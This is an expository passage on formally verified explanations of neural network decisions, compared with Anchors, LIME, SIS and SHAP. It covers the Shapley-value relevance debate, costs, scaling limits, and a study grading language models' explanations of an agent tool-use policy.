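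In Bassan and colleagues' comparison of three CIFAR-10 networks, the benefit of merging didn't grow with the size of the network, although they expect it to. Merging saved 29% of the time on the small network, 25% on the medium one and 29% on the large one. On a text classifier with few nonlinear neurons, it cut the time only from 0.71 seconds to 0.66.

The choice of activation function may matter more. In tests with ReLUs instead of sigmoids, merging reduced the explanation size at the time limit from 440 pixels to 380 on MNIST and from 849 to 701 on GTSRB, much smaller gains than in the table. These tests also had shorter time limits, which may explain some of the difference, but one would expect smaller gains with ReLUs if merging works best on neurons whose output has leveled off.

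Traversal order and radius had their usual effects. On MNIST without the 100-second comparison, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the algorithm tested the least sensitive pixels first and 231 when it tested them in sequence. Raising the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average from 59 pixels to 219 and doubled the time.

The largest apparent speedup is for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. Bassan and colleagues report 36 seconds per explanation, compared with 8,815 seconds in the original VeriX paper, a factor of almost 250. This comparison is the least reliable, since merging at most roughly halved the time in their controlled tests. Most of the difference probably comes from the verifier, the hardware and the settings.

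Bassan and colleagues compared merging only with a baseline that tests one feature at a time, so their results don't show how much time it would save when combined with the batching in VeriX+ or FaVeX. In principle the speedups could multiply, because batching reduces the number of calls and merging reduces the time for each. But a batch query lets many more features vary at once, which widens the ranges of the deleted neurons, so the smallest networks would fail more often.

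## How heuristic explanations compare in soundness, size and cost

Even with these speedups, computing a provably sufficient set for one image can take minutes or hours. Anchors and LIME usually take seconds, but they run the network only on sampled inputs and prove nothing about the rest. Whether that is good enough depends on what each method is meant to guarantee and how often its output passes a formal check.

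### What Anchors, SIS and LIME look for

Anchors returns a rule, such as "if a review contains the words 'not' and 'bad', the model calls it positive". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) require a rule's precision, the share of random inputs satisfying its conditions for which the model gives the stated prediction, to be at least τ, which they set to 0.95. The search starts with the empty rule, adds one feature at a time and keeps the ten best candidates at each step. The algorithm estimates a rule's precision by running the model on random inputs that satisfy the conditions, and it accepts the rule once these samples show with enough confidence that the precision exceeds τ. It returns the accepted rule that applies to the most inputs.

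The estimate depends on how Anchors generates random inputs. For tables, it keeps the features in the rule and copies the rest from real rows. For text, it replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, it divides the picture into segments and covers those outside the rule with another image.

Suppose the small network's features are 0 or 1, and x₂ is 1 in only 4% of the rows. The rule "x₃ = 0" then gives class 0 at least 96% of the time, so Anchors can accept it as an explanation for (1, 0, 0). A verifier would reject it, because (1, 1, 0) also satisfies the rule but has class 1.

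The sufficient input subsets (SIS) method comes from *What made you do this?* (2018). It masks features one at a time by replacing them with their average values, always choosing the feature whose masking lowers the network's confidence least. It then restores features in reverse order until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) applies the method to image networks and calls the resulting pixel sets sufficient. Here "sufficient" means only that the network makes the same decision on a single input, the image with all the other pixels masked.

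In the small network, SIS can return a feature that does not guarantee the class. At (1, 1, 1), let each feature's average be 0.5 and the threshold be f ≥ 0.1. Masking any one feature lowers f from 1.5 to 1, so SIS could mask any of the three first. Suppose it masks x₁ and then, after another tie, x₃. With x₂ at 1 and the others at 0.5, f is 0.5, so SIS returns {x₂}. But if x₁ and x₃ fall to 0 while x₂ stays at 1, f is −0.5 and the class flips.

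LIME doesn't look for a sufficient set at all. It fits a linear model to the network's output on altered copies of the input, giving nearby copies more weight, and the user decides how many of the top features to show. If we ran the small network on all eight inputs of 0 and 1 and weighted them equally, the best linear fit to the class would be

0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.75x₃.

At (1, 0, 0) the abductive explanation is {x₂, x₃}, but this LIME fit gives x₁ and x₂ the same importance, so its top two features could be either {x₂, x₃} or {x₁, x₃}. Giving more weight to nearby copies breaks the tie in favor of x₂. This weighting doesn't help in every case, and LIME has no test to detect when it fails.

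### Checking the features with a solver

To test a heuristic explanation, we fix its features, let all the others vary and use a verifier to search for a counterexample. With a complete verifier, one call determines whether the fixed features are sufficient. If they are, one more call per fixed feature shows whether any can be dropped.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) illustrates this with a small tree ensemble that sorts animals into seven classes. According to Anchors, the model calls a pit viper a reptile because it has no hair, teeth or fins and gives no milk. A toad in the same data set also fits this description, but the model calls it an amphibian. The model doesn't use hair or teeth at all. Anchors may have picked them because it samples whole rows, where hair, for example, tends to go with milk.

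They then tested both methods on five tabular data sets, using ensembles with 50 trees per class and explaining every distinct row. They helped LIME by supplying the number of features in an abductive explanation for the same row. The formal explanations in the table come from repairing or shrinking the anchors.

| Data set (features) | LIME sets not sufficient | Anchors not sufficient | Average anchor | Average abductive explanation | Average smallest explanation |
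|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (12) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending (9) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (15) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS (11) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German credit (21) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

The anchors are shorter in every row, mostly because they leave out features needed to guarantee the prediction. On the lending data, where anchors were almost as long as abductive explanations, 97% of the anchors were abductive explanations. On the German credit data, the smallest abductive explanations all had at least three features, so no anchor with one or two features could be sufficient. It is therefore only fair to compare the sizes of feature sets that pass the same test.

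LIME's sets had as many features as an abductive explanation, so the insufficient ones had the wrong features rather than too few. LIME also produced, more often than Anchors, sets that were sufficient but included an unnecessary feature. On the COMPAS data, these made up 20.6% of LIME's sets and 1.7% of Anchors' sets.

Anchors took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds per row on average. Checking an explanation took at most 0.17 seconds on four of the data sets and 1.33 seconds on the German credit data. These times are for tree ensembles, which are much easier for a solver than neural networks of comparable accuracy.

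### Counting the exceptions

A single counterexample is enough to fail this test, so the percentages don't show whether a rule fails often or almost never. In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured this for binarized networks with about 25 neurons per layer. They wrote the network and the anchor as one logical formula and used a model counter, a program that estimates how many inputs satisfy a formula. The precision of an anchor is then

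(inputs that satisfy the rule and get the original class) / (inputs that satisfy the rule).

They computed anchors for 300 inputs from each of three data sets. Anchors estimated an average precision of over 0.99. The average gap between its estimate and the counted value was:

| Data set | All inputs that satisfy the rule | Only inputs close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
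| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the adult data, the rules held for only about 65% of the possible inputs. Even among "close" inputs, which differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, about one in five got the other class.

Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates are often unrealistically high. But their count gives every combination of feature values the same weight, while Anchors draws the values of features outside the explanation from real data rows. The two figures describe different populations, so both can be correct, and the gap doesn't show that Anchors sampled badly.

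The counter's guaranteed accuracy is also too weak to support the result by itself. At the settings used, each count has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, which isn't accurate enough to distinguish a precision of 0.99 from one of 0.65. The result depends instead on the much smaller errors seen in practice, about 4% in earlier tests.

### Results on images

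Bassan and colleagues' 2025 paper on merging neurons contains the most direct recent comparison on neural networks. They ran Anchors and SIS on 100 images per data set, with the same networks and radii as in their main experiments, and measured how often the selected pixels were sufficient.

| Method | MNIST: sufficient, time | CIFAR-10: sufficient, time | GTSRB: sufficient, time |
|---|---|---|---|
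| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Verified, with merging | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

Anchors was between about 200 and 70,000 times faster than the verified method, but at most a quarter of its sets were sufficient. SIS produced an even smaller share of sufficient sets and was far slower than Anchors. On MNIST, it took longer than the verified method. The original SIS runs the network once for every remaining pixel before masking the next one, or about 308,000 times for an MNIST image. A later version uses gradients to mask many pixels at a time.

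The percentages can overstate or understate how well a method chooses pixels. If an image is robust within the radius, any set of pixels passes, so some of the successes may not be due to the method. The verifier, CORA, can also return "unknown", so some of the sets that did not pass may be sufficient too. Testing random sets of the same size would have given a useful baseline.

In the earlier tests of anchors for text and of LIME and SHAP on robot navigation, most of the selected sets were not sufficient either.

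Bassan and colleagues don't report how many pixels the heuristic sets contained. The VeriX paper does, for different networks and radii:

| Method | MNIST: pixels, time | GTSRB: pixels, time |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181, 175 s | 357, 854 s |
| Anchors | 495, 13 s | 558, 26 s |
| LIME | 433, 9 s | 453, 8 s |

Here the heuristic sets are larger than the proven ones, the reverse of the result for tables. One reason is that Anchors selects whole segments of an image, so it includes many pixels besides the few that matter. The methods also solve different problems. VeriX lets a free pixel change only slightly, while Anchors replaces everything outside the rule with another picture. In a 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues again report that VeriX+ produces much smaller explanations than LIME and Anchors but takes longer.

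A large set can still fail. Wu and colleagues laid the pixels selected by Anchors over other images from the same data set and counted how many of 100 explanations kept the original class every time:

| Number of other images | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85% | 52% | 40% | 37% |
| GTSRB | 72% | 23% | 16% | 15% |

In one case, the network classified the pixels from a "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. The VeriX paper contrasts these results with 100% for VeriX, but that figure refers to small changes within the radius. The paper doesn't run the same test on VeriX's explanations, and VeriX's proofs don't cover replaced backgrounds.

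The decline is also roughly what we would expect from rules that allow exceptions. A rule with 99% precision has a 90% chance of holding on all of 10 random backgrounds, a 37% chance on all of 100, and almost no chance on all of 1,000. The results therefore show that anchors have exceptions, which the method allows, but not that its precision estimates are wrong.

For traffic signs, Bassan and colleagues also compared the explanations with hand-drawn boxes around the signs. About 93% of the pixels in their explanations lay inside the box, compared with 60% for Anchors. This suggests that their explanations focus more closely on the sign, but a correct explanation of a network that relies on the background would score badly on this measure.

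### When a rule that usually holds is enough

Anchors is designed to find rules that hold for most inputs from a certain distribution, and it does well by that standard. Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for one part of a data set and applied them to rows from another part. For ensembles of boosted trees, the rules predicted the model's class correctly in 96.2% of cases on the adult data, 94.8% on recidivism and 99.3% on lending. Ignatiev and colleagues, using smaller ensembles, found counterexamples for 80.5%, 99.4% and 3.0% of anchors on the same three data sets. So a rule can be right for about 95% of the real people it covers and still have a counterexample, which means it fails the formal test.

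Short rules also help people predict a model's output. In the same paper, 26 students who knew some machine learning tried to do this for new inputs, and could answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor, they were right in 93% to 100% of the predictions they made, depending on the task, compared with 58% to 98% after one LIME explanation and 55% to 83% with no explanation. They were also more cautious with anchors. On the adult data, they made a prediction in 43% of cases after one anchor and 89% after one LIME explanation. With two explanations on the same data, however, they were slightly more accurate with LIME (90%) than with anchors (87%).

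The study didn't include formal explanations, so it doesn't show which kind is more useful. But a person would probably struggle to apply a list of several hundred pixels to a new image. Even with tabular data, each additional condition makes a rule apply to fewer people, so a nine-feature explanation of a credit decision would fit few applicants other than the one who received it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether size is the best measure of an explanation's quality, and suggest evaluating explanations with people.

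This defense works best against the tests on tabular data, where the solver could choose any combination of values, so many of its counterexamples may describe people who couldn't exist. But the toad was an actual row of the data, and an anchor doesn't indicate which inputs are its exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same input, though they consider this unlikely. Two sufficient sets for different classes over the same region can never apply to the same input, because it would then need two classes. This difference matters to someone challenging a refusal, because a rule that also covers approved applicants doesn't fully explain why she was refused.

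The image results are harder to dismiss as a product of odd inputs, because a counterexample within a radius of 0.01 looks the same as the original to a person. However, a worst-case search found it, and random noise of the same size might almost never change the class. Such a failure may reveal more about the network's fragility than about the choice of pixels. It matters more if someone might manipulate the input than if the only threat is ordinary camera noise.

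LIME has to be defended on different grounds because its explanations come with no stated precision. They are meant to describe the model near one input, without specifying how far from that input the description holds. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to every row of the test data, its linear models predicted the outputs of neural networks correctly in only 66% to 80% of cases. They still recommend LIME for some inputs close to the decision boundary, where anchors also become long. For one person whose predicted probability of a high income was 57%, the anchor contained nine of the twelve features.

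### Using heuristics and solvers together

The two approaches can be combined by using a heuristic to suggest features and a verifier to check them. VeriX does this when it orders pixels by sensitivity. Bassan and colleagues also tried ordering them by Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. On MNIST, the resulting explanations averaged 176 pixels, compared with 153 for the sensitivity order and 231 for a plain pass through the image. The time hardly changed, ranging from 90 to 98 seconds.

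Ignatiev and colleagues use the heuristic set to decide the order in which features are tested. To repair a set that isn't sufficient, their algorithm fixes every feature, tries to free those outside the heuristic set, and then tries those inside it. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation keeps "no milk" and "no fins", drops hair and teeth, and adds that the animal has a backbone and a tail but no feathers or legs. If the set is already sufficient, the solver can start from that set alone and try to drop its features, which takes far fewer calls when the set is small.

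A repair doesn't always stay close to the original explanation. For the small network at (1, 1, 1), SIS returned {x₂}. If the repair algorithm tests x₁ first, it frees x₁, has to keep x₃, and then frees x₂, so it returns {x₃}, which shares no features with the original set. If it tests x₃ first, it returns {x₁, x₂}. Ignatiev and colleagues accept that repairs may not be close to the original because finding the one with the fewest changes is probably a much harder problem.

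On the tree ensembles, a repair took between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds on average for four data sets and 8.3 seconds for the German credit data. Computing a smallest explanation for the German data took 63 seconds. Repairs for image networks would take much longer, because most heuristic sets fail the first check and the algorithm must then test every pixel. The batching from VeriX+ should help, since a single call could test whether a large group of pixels outside the heuristic set can be freed.

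## The dispute over Shapley values and feature relevance

SHAP scores features instead of selecting a set, so a solver can test its output only after the user decides how many of the top features to keep. Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have instead compared the scores with formal explanations by checking which features get any credit. They find that a feature that appears in no formal explanation can score higher than one that does, and conclude that Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, are inadequate for explaining predictions.

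### Shapley values and relevance

Lloyd Shapley proposed his values in 1953 to measure how much each player contributes to a cooperative game. The players join in random order, and a player's Shapley value is the average amount by which its arrival changes the group's earnings. When SHAP explains a prediction, the players are the features, and a feature joins when we fix it at its value in the explained input v. The earnings come from a value function φ. In SHAP, φ(S) is the model's average output when the features in S are fixed and the others vary at random. With m features, the score of feature i is

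Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. By hitting-set duality, a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one.

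### A classifier with a switch

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use the classifier "(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃)" to show that scores and relevance can disagree. Here x₁ works as a switch. If it is 1, the class equals x₂, and if it is 0, the class equals x₃. With all eight inputs equally likely, the value function is:

| Fixed features S | φ(S) at (1, 0, 1), class 0 | φ(S) at (1, 1, 1), class 1 |
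|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| x₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 1 |

At (1, 0, 1), the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, so x₃ is irrelevant. Its score, with S equal to the empty set, {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₁, x₂} in turn, is

1/3 (3/4 − 1/2) + 1/6 (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/6 (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 (0 − 0) = 1/8.

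The other two features score −1/4 and −3/8. At (1, 1, 1), the abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three features are relevant. But the score of x₁ is

1/3 (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/6 (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/3 (1 − 1) = 0,

while x₂ scores 3/8 and x₃ scores 1/8.

In the first case, x₃ gets credit because φ also averages over inputs where the switch is 0, and x₃ decides the class for those inputs. In the second, fixing the switch at 1 raises the average if x₂ is already fixed at 1 and lowers it by the same amount if x₃ is already fixed at 1 instead, so the two effects cancel.

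A small change in the input distribution can break the cancellation. If x₂ were 1 in 60% of inputs instead of half, x₁ would score 0.025. By contrast, x₃ has a positive score at (1, 0, 1) under any distribution in which the features are independent and x₁ and x₃ are each sometimes 0.

The small network from earlier sections has the same property. With inputs of 0 and 1, the irrelevant feature x₁ scores 1/12 at (1, 0, 0), which is smaller in magnitude than the scores of x₂ (−7/24) and x₃ (−5/12). In an example from *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023), the irrelevant feature has the largest score in magnitude. The class is 1 when x₄ is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the class is 0, and x₄ is irrelevant because the values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ guarantee that class whatever x₄ is. Yet x₄ scores 0.17, while the three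 relevant features score −0.12 each.

### How often they disagree

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables, at all 16 inputs of each.

| Mismatch | Functions where it occurs for at least one input |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.9% |
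| The first and third occur together | 4.0% |

The problem is less common for a single prediction than these percentages suggest, because a function counts if the problem occurs for just one of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for about 10% of the million or so inputs. In roughly 1,500 cases, every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such wrong rankings exist for Boolean functions with any number of variables.

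Most Boolean functions are of no practical interest, so Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six benchmark data sets. The share of inputs with a wrong ranking ranged from 3% to 59%. Because these data sets are themselves artificial logical functions, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examined two decision trees from other publications. The ranking was wrong for 19.7% of inputs to a tree that diagnoses meningitis and about 17% of inputs to one that judges whether fruit is ripe. For five decision diagrams built from public data, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

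None of these classifiers is a neural network. Exact Shapley values require too much computation for a network of realistic size, so the experiments don't show how often a trained network's Shapley values would conflict with feature relevance.

### Errors in SHAP's estimates

The discussion so far concerns exact Shapley values, but the SHAP tool only estimates them from samples. Huang and Marques-Silva also criticize these estimates. They ran SHAP on the six benchmark trees, using uniformly sampled data so that SHAP and the exact calculation assumed the same distribution. The estimates never matched the exact scores, and the two methods ranked the features in the same order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs (3.5%).

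Matching the whole order is a strict requirement, since ten features form 45 pairs and one wrong pair counts as a failure. For 70% of the inputs, SHAP got at most eight pairs wrong. A better estimator could fix these errors, but it would also bring x₃'s score closer to its exact Shapley value of 1/8, even though x₃ is irrelevant.

### Is relevance the right test?

A defender of SHAP can answer that Shapley values measure a feature's average effect, not whether the feature is needed for a guarantee. For one patient in the meningitis tree, age together with either place of residence or the absence of vomiting guarantees the predicted class. Petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, are irrelevant, but their absence has a score of −0.143, about three times the size of the scores for vomiting and residence. For another patient, the presence of petechiae is enough to guarantee the same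 class. Their absence therefore counts against that class on average, although it makes no difference to the first patient. A doctor might well want to know this, provided she doesn't take the score as a reason for the decision.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), by the same two researchers, rejects the defence of Shapley values based on the sign of the score, because an irrelevant feature plays no role in either setting or changing the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva also cite a 2010 claim by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, advocates of Shapley values, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The claim is true in the sense that a feature scores 0 if fixing it never changes φ, but false if "influence" means relevance to this particular input. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that the word had no formal definition and rely on its ordinary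 meaning. Many users probably do read the scores as measures of relevance to the particular input, so the warning is justified, but the mathematics of Shapley values is not at fault.

They also prove that an adversarial example that changes a minimal set of features never changes an irrelevant one, and present this as further support. The result adds less than it seems to, because a minimal set of features that can flip the class is a contrastive explanation, so the result follows directly from the definition of relevance.

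The scores also depend on the value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give the example of a regression tree that outputs −0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). At (1, 1), fixing x₁ guarantees the output, but x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1/4. If the output at (0, 0) were −1 instead, x₁ would score 1/16, although the relevance of both features would be the same. (Létoffé and colleagues count an output within 0.5 of the original as unchanged. By that definition 1.5 is unchanged too, which would make x₂ relevant, so the example needs a slightly smaller tolerance.)

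A classifier with more than two classes has the same problem if φ averages the class numbers, because renumbering the classes then changes the scores. People usually avoid this by applying SHAP to the probability of one class. Some versions of SHAP replace the average over free features with a single reference input, called a baseline. Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their first experiments mismatches were even more frequent with baselines, but they give no figures.

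Critics of Shapley values respond to the objection that their classifiers are contrived by arguing that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that Shapley values always identify the features that matter, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how far to trust the scores of one trained network. The experiments also assume that all inputs are equally likely, and a realistic distribution would change the scores.

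Relevance has its own limits as a standard. It doesn't measure degree, so a feature in one long explanation out of a thousand is as relevant as one in all of them. It also depends on the allowed region. For example, in the small network at (1, 0, 0), no feature is relevant if features can move by at most 0.25.

### Scores built from formal explanations

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function. Their φ(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. If we fix the features one at a time in some order, exactly one of them completes a sufficient set (unless the empty set is already sufficient). A feature's new score is the share of all orders in which it is that feature. Political scientists use the same calculation, the Shapley–Shubik index, to measure the power of voters. For the classifier with the switch, the scores become:

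| Feature | Old score at (1, 0, 1) | New score | Old score at (1, 1, 1) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x₂ | −3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| x₃ | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/6 |

A feature now scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and renumbering the classes does not change the scores. Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the scores stay the same if φ(S) is instead 1 whenever freeing S can change the prediction. However, the new scores are never negative, so they no longer show whether a feature's value counts for or against the class.

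Their paper also describes a smaller repair that works with the existing SHAP tool. It replaces the classifier with a function that outputs 1 for inputs in the same class as v and 0 for all others. In a test on six small decision trees with 112 inputs, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. But the trees came from an earlier paper that used them to expose problems with more than two classes, which is where this change helps. With two classes, the new function is either the original classifier or its opposite, so the scores keep their size and at most change sign. At (1, 0, 1), x₃ would still get −1/8.

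A simpler alternative is to score a feature by counting the abductive explanations that contain it. In their paper on the inadequacy of Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva propose a weighted count of this kind, which also served to compare groups of similar inputs. At (1, 1, 1), x₂ occurs in both explanations and the other two features occur in one each. An irrelevant feature occurs in none, so it scores 0. Other researchers have since proposed scores based on further indices of voting power.

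### What the repairs cost

Ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time to compute exactly for decision trees and some related Boolean circuits if the features are independent. Létoffé and colleagues prove that their sufficiency-based scores are NP-hard to compute for the same family of circuits. Some increase in difficulty was unavoidable, because any score that is 0 for every irrelevant feature and no others shows which features are relevant. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for these circuits and Σ₂ᴾ-complete for classifiers in general.

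Létoffé and colleagues report no running times for neural networks. Applying the definition directly would require a verifier to check every set of features, or about a billion calls for 30 features. Counting occurrences requires a complete list of abductive explanations, and the neuron with 20 inputs from an earlier section has 184,756.

Sampling could reduce the computation. Given a random order of the features, binary search can find the feature that completes a sufficient set, which takes about ten verifier calls for 784 pixels. With a complete verifier, an irrelevant feature always gets an estimated score of zero, because it never completes a sufficient set. But the scores of 784 pixels average only 1/784, so distinguishing pixels by their scores would take thousands of orders and tens of thousands of calls, compared with a few hundred to a thousand for one VeriX+ explanation.

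*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a July 2026 conference talk by Marques-Silva, describes an option that needs much less computation, which is to restrict the allowed inputs to a finite sample, such as the training data. A set of features is then sufficient if every row of the sample that agrees with v on those features has the same class. One pass through the rows checks this for any kind of model, without a verifier. There are at most as many contrastive explanations as rows, and a program can find all of them, or one abductive explanation, in polynomial time.

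However, the guarantee covers only the rows in the sample. One example in the talk explains the input (1, 1, 1, 1) using a sample of seven rows with four features. The contrastive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₄}, so by duality the abductive ones are {x₁} and {x₂, x₄}. But {x₂, x₄} is sufficient only because no other row has a 1 for both x₂ and x₄. With many features and few rows, most sets of features would count as sufficient for this reason.

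## Practical uses, and where the guarantee can fail

Researchers have mostly used formal explanations to inspect small networks and unusual inputs. A more recent use is to grade the explanations that language models give.

### Inspecting networks and inputs

Wu and colleagues used VeriX+ to study adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered to fool it. They compared two MNIST digit networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and one adversarially, with ε at 5%. The explanation sizes exclude images that were robust within this radius.

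| | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | 23.7% | 82.7% |
| Robust images among correctly classified originals | 4% | 52.3% |
| Explanation size, originals classified correctly | 177 px | 128 px |
| Explanation size, originals classified incorrectly | 399 px | 311 px |
| Explanation size, attacked images classified correctly | 466 px | 299 px |

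Wu and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained network has learned which pixels carry the key information and needs fewer of them. A simpler reading is that explanation size within a radius measures robustness, so a network trained for robustness should have smaller explanations whatever it has learned about digits. The table understates the difference, since the averages for correctly classified originals would be about 170 and 61 pixels if robust images counted as having empty explanations.

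Explanations were also larger when the network was wrong, so a large explanation can serve as a warning. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving a digit classifier images that weren't digits. They cropped 300 traffic signs and 300 CIFAR-10 photographs, converted them to grayscale, and ran them through the classifier along with 300 real digits. A randomly chosen traffic sign had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 98% of the time, and a CIFAR-10 photograph did so about 93% of the time. Explanation size separated the groups better than the network's confidence did.

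However, computing the confidence takes one run of the network, while each VeriX+ explanation takes many verifier calls. Gray photographs look very different from white digits on a black background, so counting black pixels might also tell them apart. Wu and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate a use, not to beat the best detectors.

The two transformers in the VeriX+ experiments provide examples of explanations outside these benchmarks. Wu and colleagues explain the film-review classifier's decision on "one of the more intelligent children's movies to hit theaters this year". If "intelligent" and "movies" stay fixed, no small change to the embeddings of the other words can flip the predicted sentiment. For the aircraft network, they show one camera image where the transformer's explanation is more compact than a fully connected network's.

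### Grading explanations by language models

An AI agent may ask to use a tool, for example to send a file, and a policy then allows or blocks the request. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can name the facts behind such a decision. Their policy is a list of nine rules, not a neural network, and it uses ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and whether the message contains credentials. It has only 124,416 possible inputs, so a program can find every abductive explanation by checking every input.

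The language model is given one request and the decision, but not the policy. It has 30 turns to submit altered requests or query whether a set of features is sufficient. Its answer is correct only if it exactly matches one of the abductive explanations.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in 58% of 120 cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 16%. Telling both models to remove any unneeded feature raised their scores to 75% and 43%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50%, mainly because it often failed to answer in the required format.

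Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 worked examples of the deletion algorithm. It was right in 92% of 64 cases, compared with 81% for Haiku with the extra instruction, though the gap could be due to chance. But the trained model had learned a routine that suited this policy. On three public policies it had never seen, 94% of its answers were sufficient but only 48% were also minimal, while Haiku got all 47 cases right.

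The formal explanations are useful here as an answer key for checking whether a language model's wrong answer left out a necessary fact or included an unnecessary one. In this experiment, they revealed that the trained model had kept only half of the skill. The language model isn't needed to explain the policy itself, since the deletion algorithm always succeeds with ten sufficiency checks.

### How far the methods scale

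De Palma and colleagues explained what are probably the largest image networks in this literature, convolutional networks with about 230,000 ReLUs. An explanation took more than an hour on average, even though the images were no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. They tested only feedforward ReLU networks, which are easier to verify, and expect other architectures to require better verifiers.

Formal methods have so far explained only small, specialized transformers. The film-review classifier accepts up to 1,000 tokens (words or word pieces), but it has a single output. A language model selects one of tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so a proof would have to rule out all the others. Each selection also affects the next input. Wu and colleagues state that VeriX+ does not yet scale to large language models, which they attribute to the difficulty of the problem itself.

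*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) gets closer by explaining only a circuit, a group of connected parts of a model that together perform one task. This circuit chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani started with a variant of the 2019 language model GPT-2 that had simpler attention and activation functions. He removed its normalization layers, replaced selected attention heads with short programs, and adjusted those heads until the model behaved correctly. The final circuit has three connections.

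The proofs cover 1,280 listed prompts and took 67 seconds. They show that the circuit chooses the right mark on every prompt, and that it still does so if each value in its final internal state shifts by up to 0.01. Running the circuit on all the prompts would establish the first result, but not the second. Somani states that the proofs do not cover the unmodified model, and he reports a counterexample outside the listed prompts. On a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that made no errors on new test prompts included all 144 attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model.

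### What a correct explanation leaves open

A user can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct explanation if she doesn't know there are others. At the input (0, 0, 0), the small network has the abductive explanations {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. Someone who sees only the first might try to change the decision by raising x₁, which can't work because x₂ and x₃ still guarantee class 0. A contrastive explanation is a better guide to which inputs to change.

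In Arunkumar and colleagues' policy, 52% of requests have more than one abductive explanation. If a request breaks two rules, for example, an audit log might name only the facts behind one of them. A developer who corrects only those facts will find the request blocked again.

The choice between explanations also gives power to whoever provides them. If a bank has two valid explanations for refusing a loan and only one includes the applicant's postcode, it can show her the other without saying anything false. To show that the postcode is irrelevant, the bank would have to prove that it appears in no abductive explanation, which is much harder than finding one explanation without it.

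Abductive explanations of this kind also guarantee only the class, not the model's confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes this limit for ensembles of decision trees. In the small network at (1, 1, 1), fixing x₃ guarantees class 1, but f can still fall from 1.5 to 0.5.

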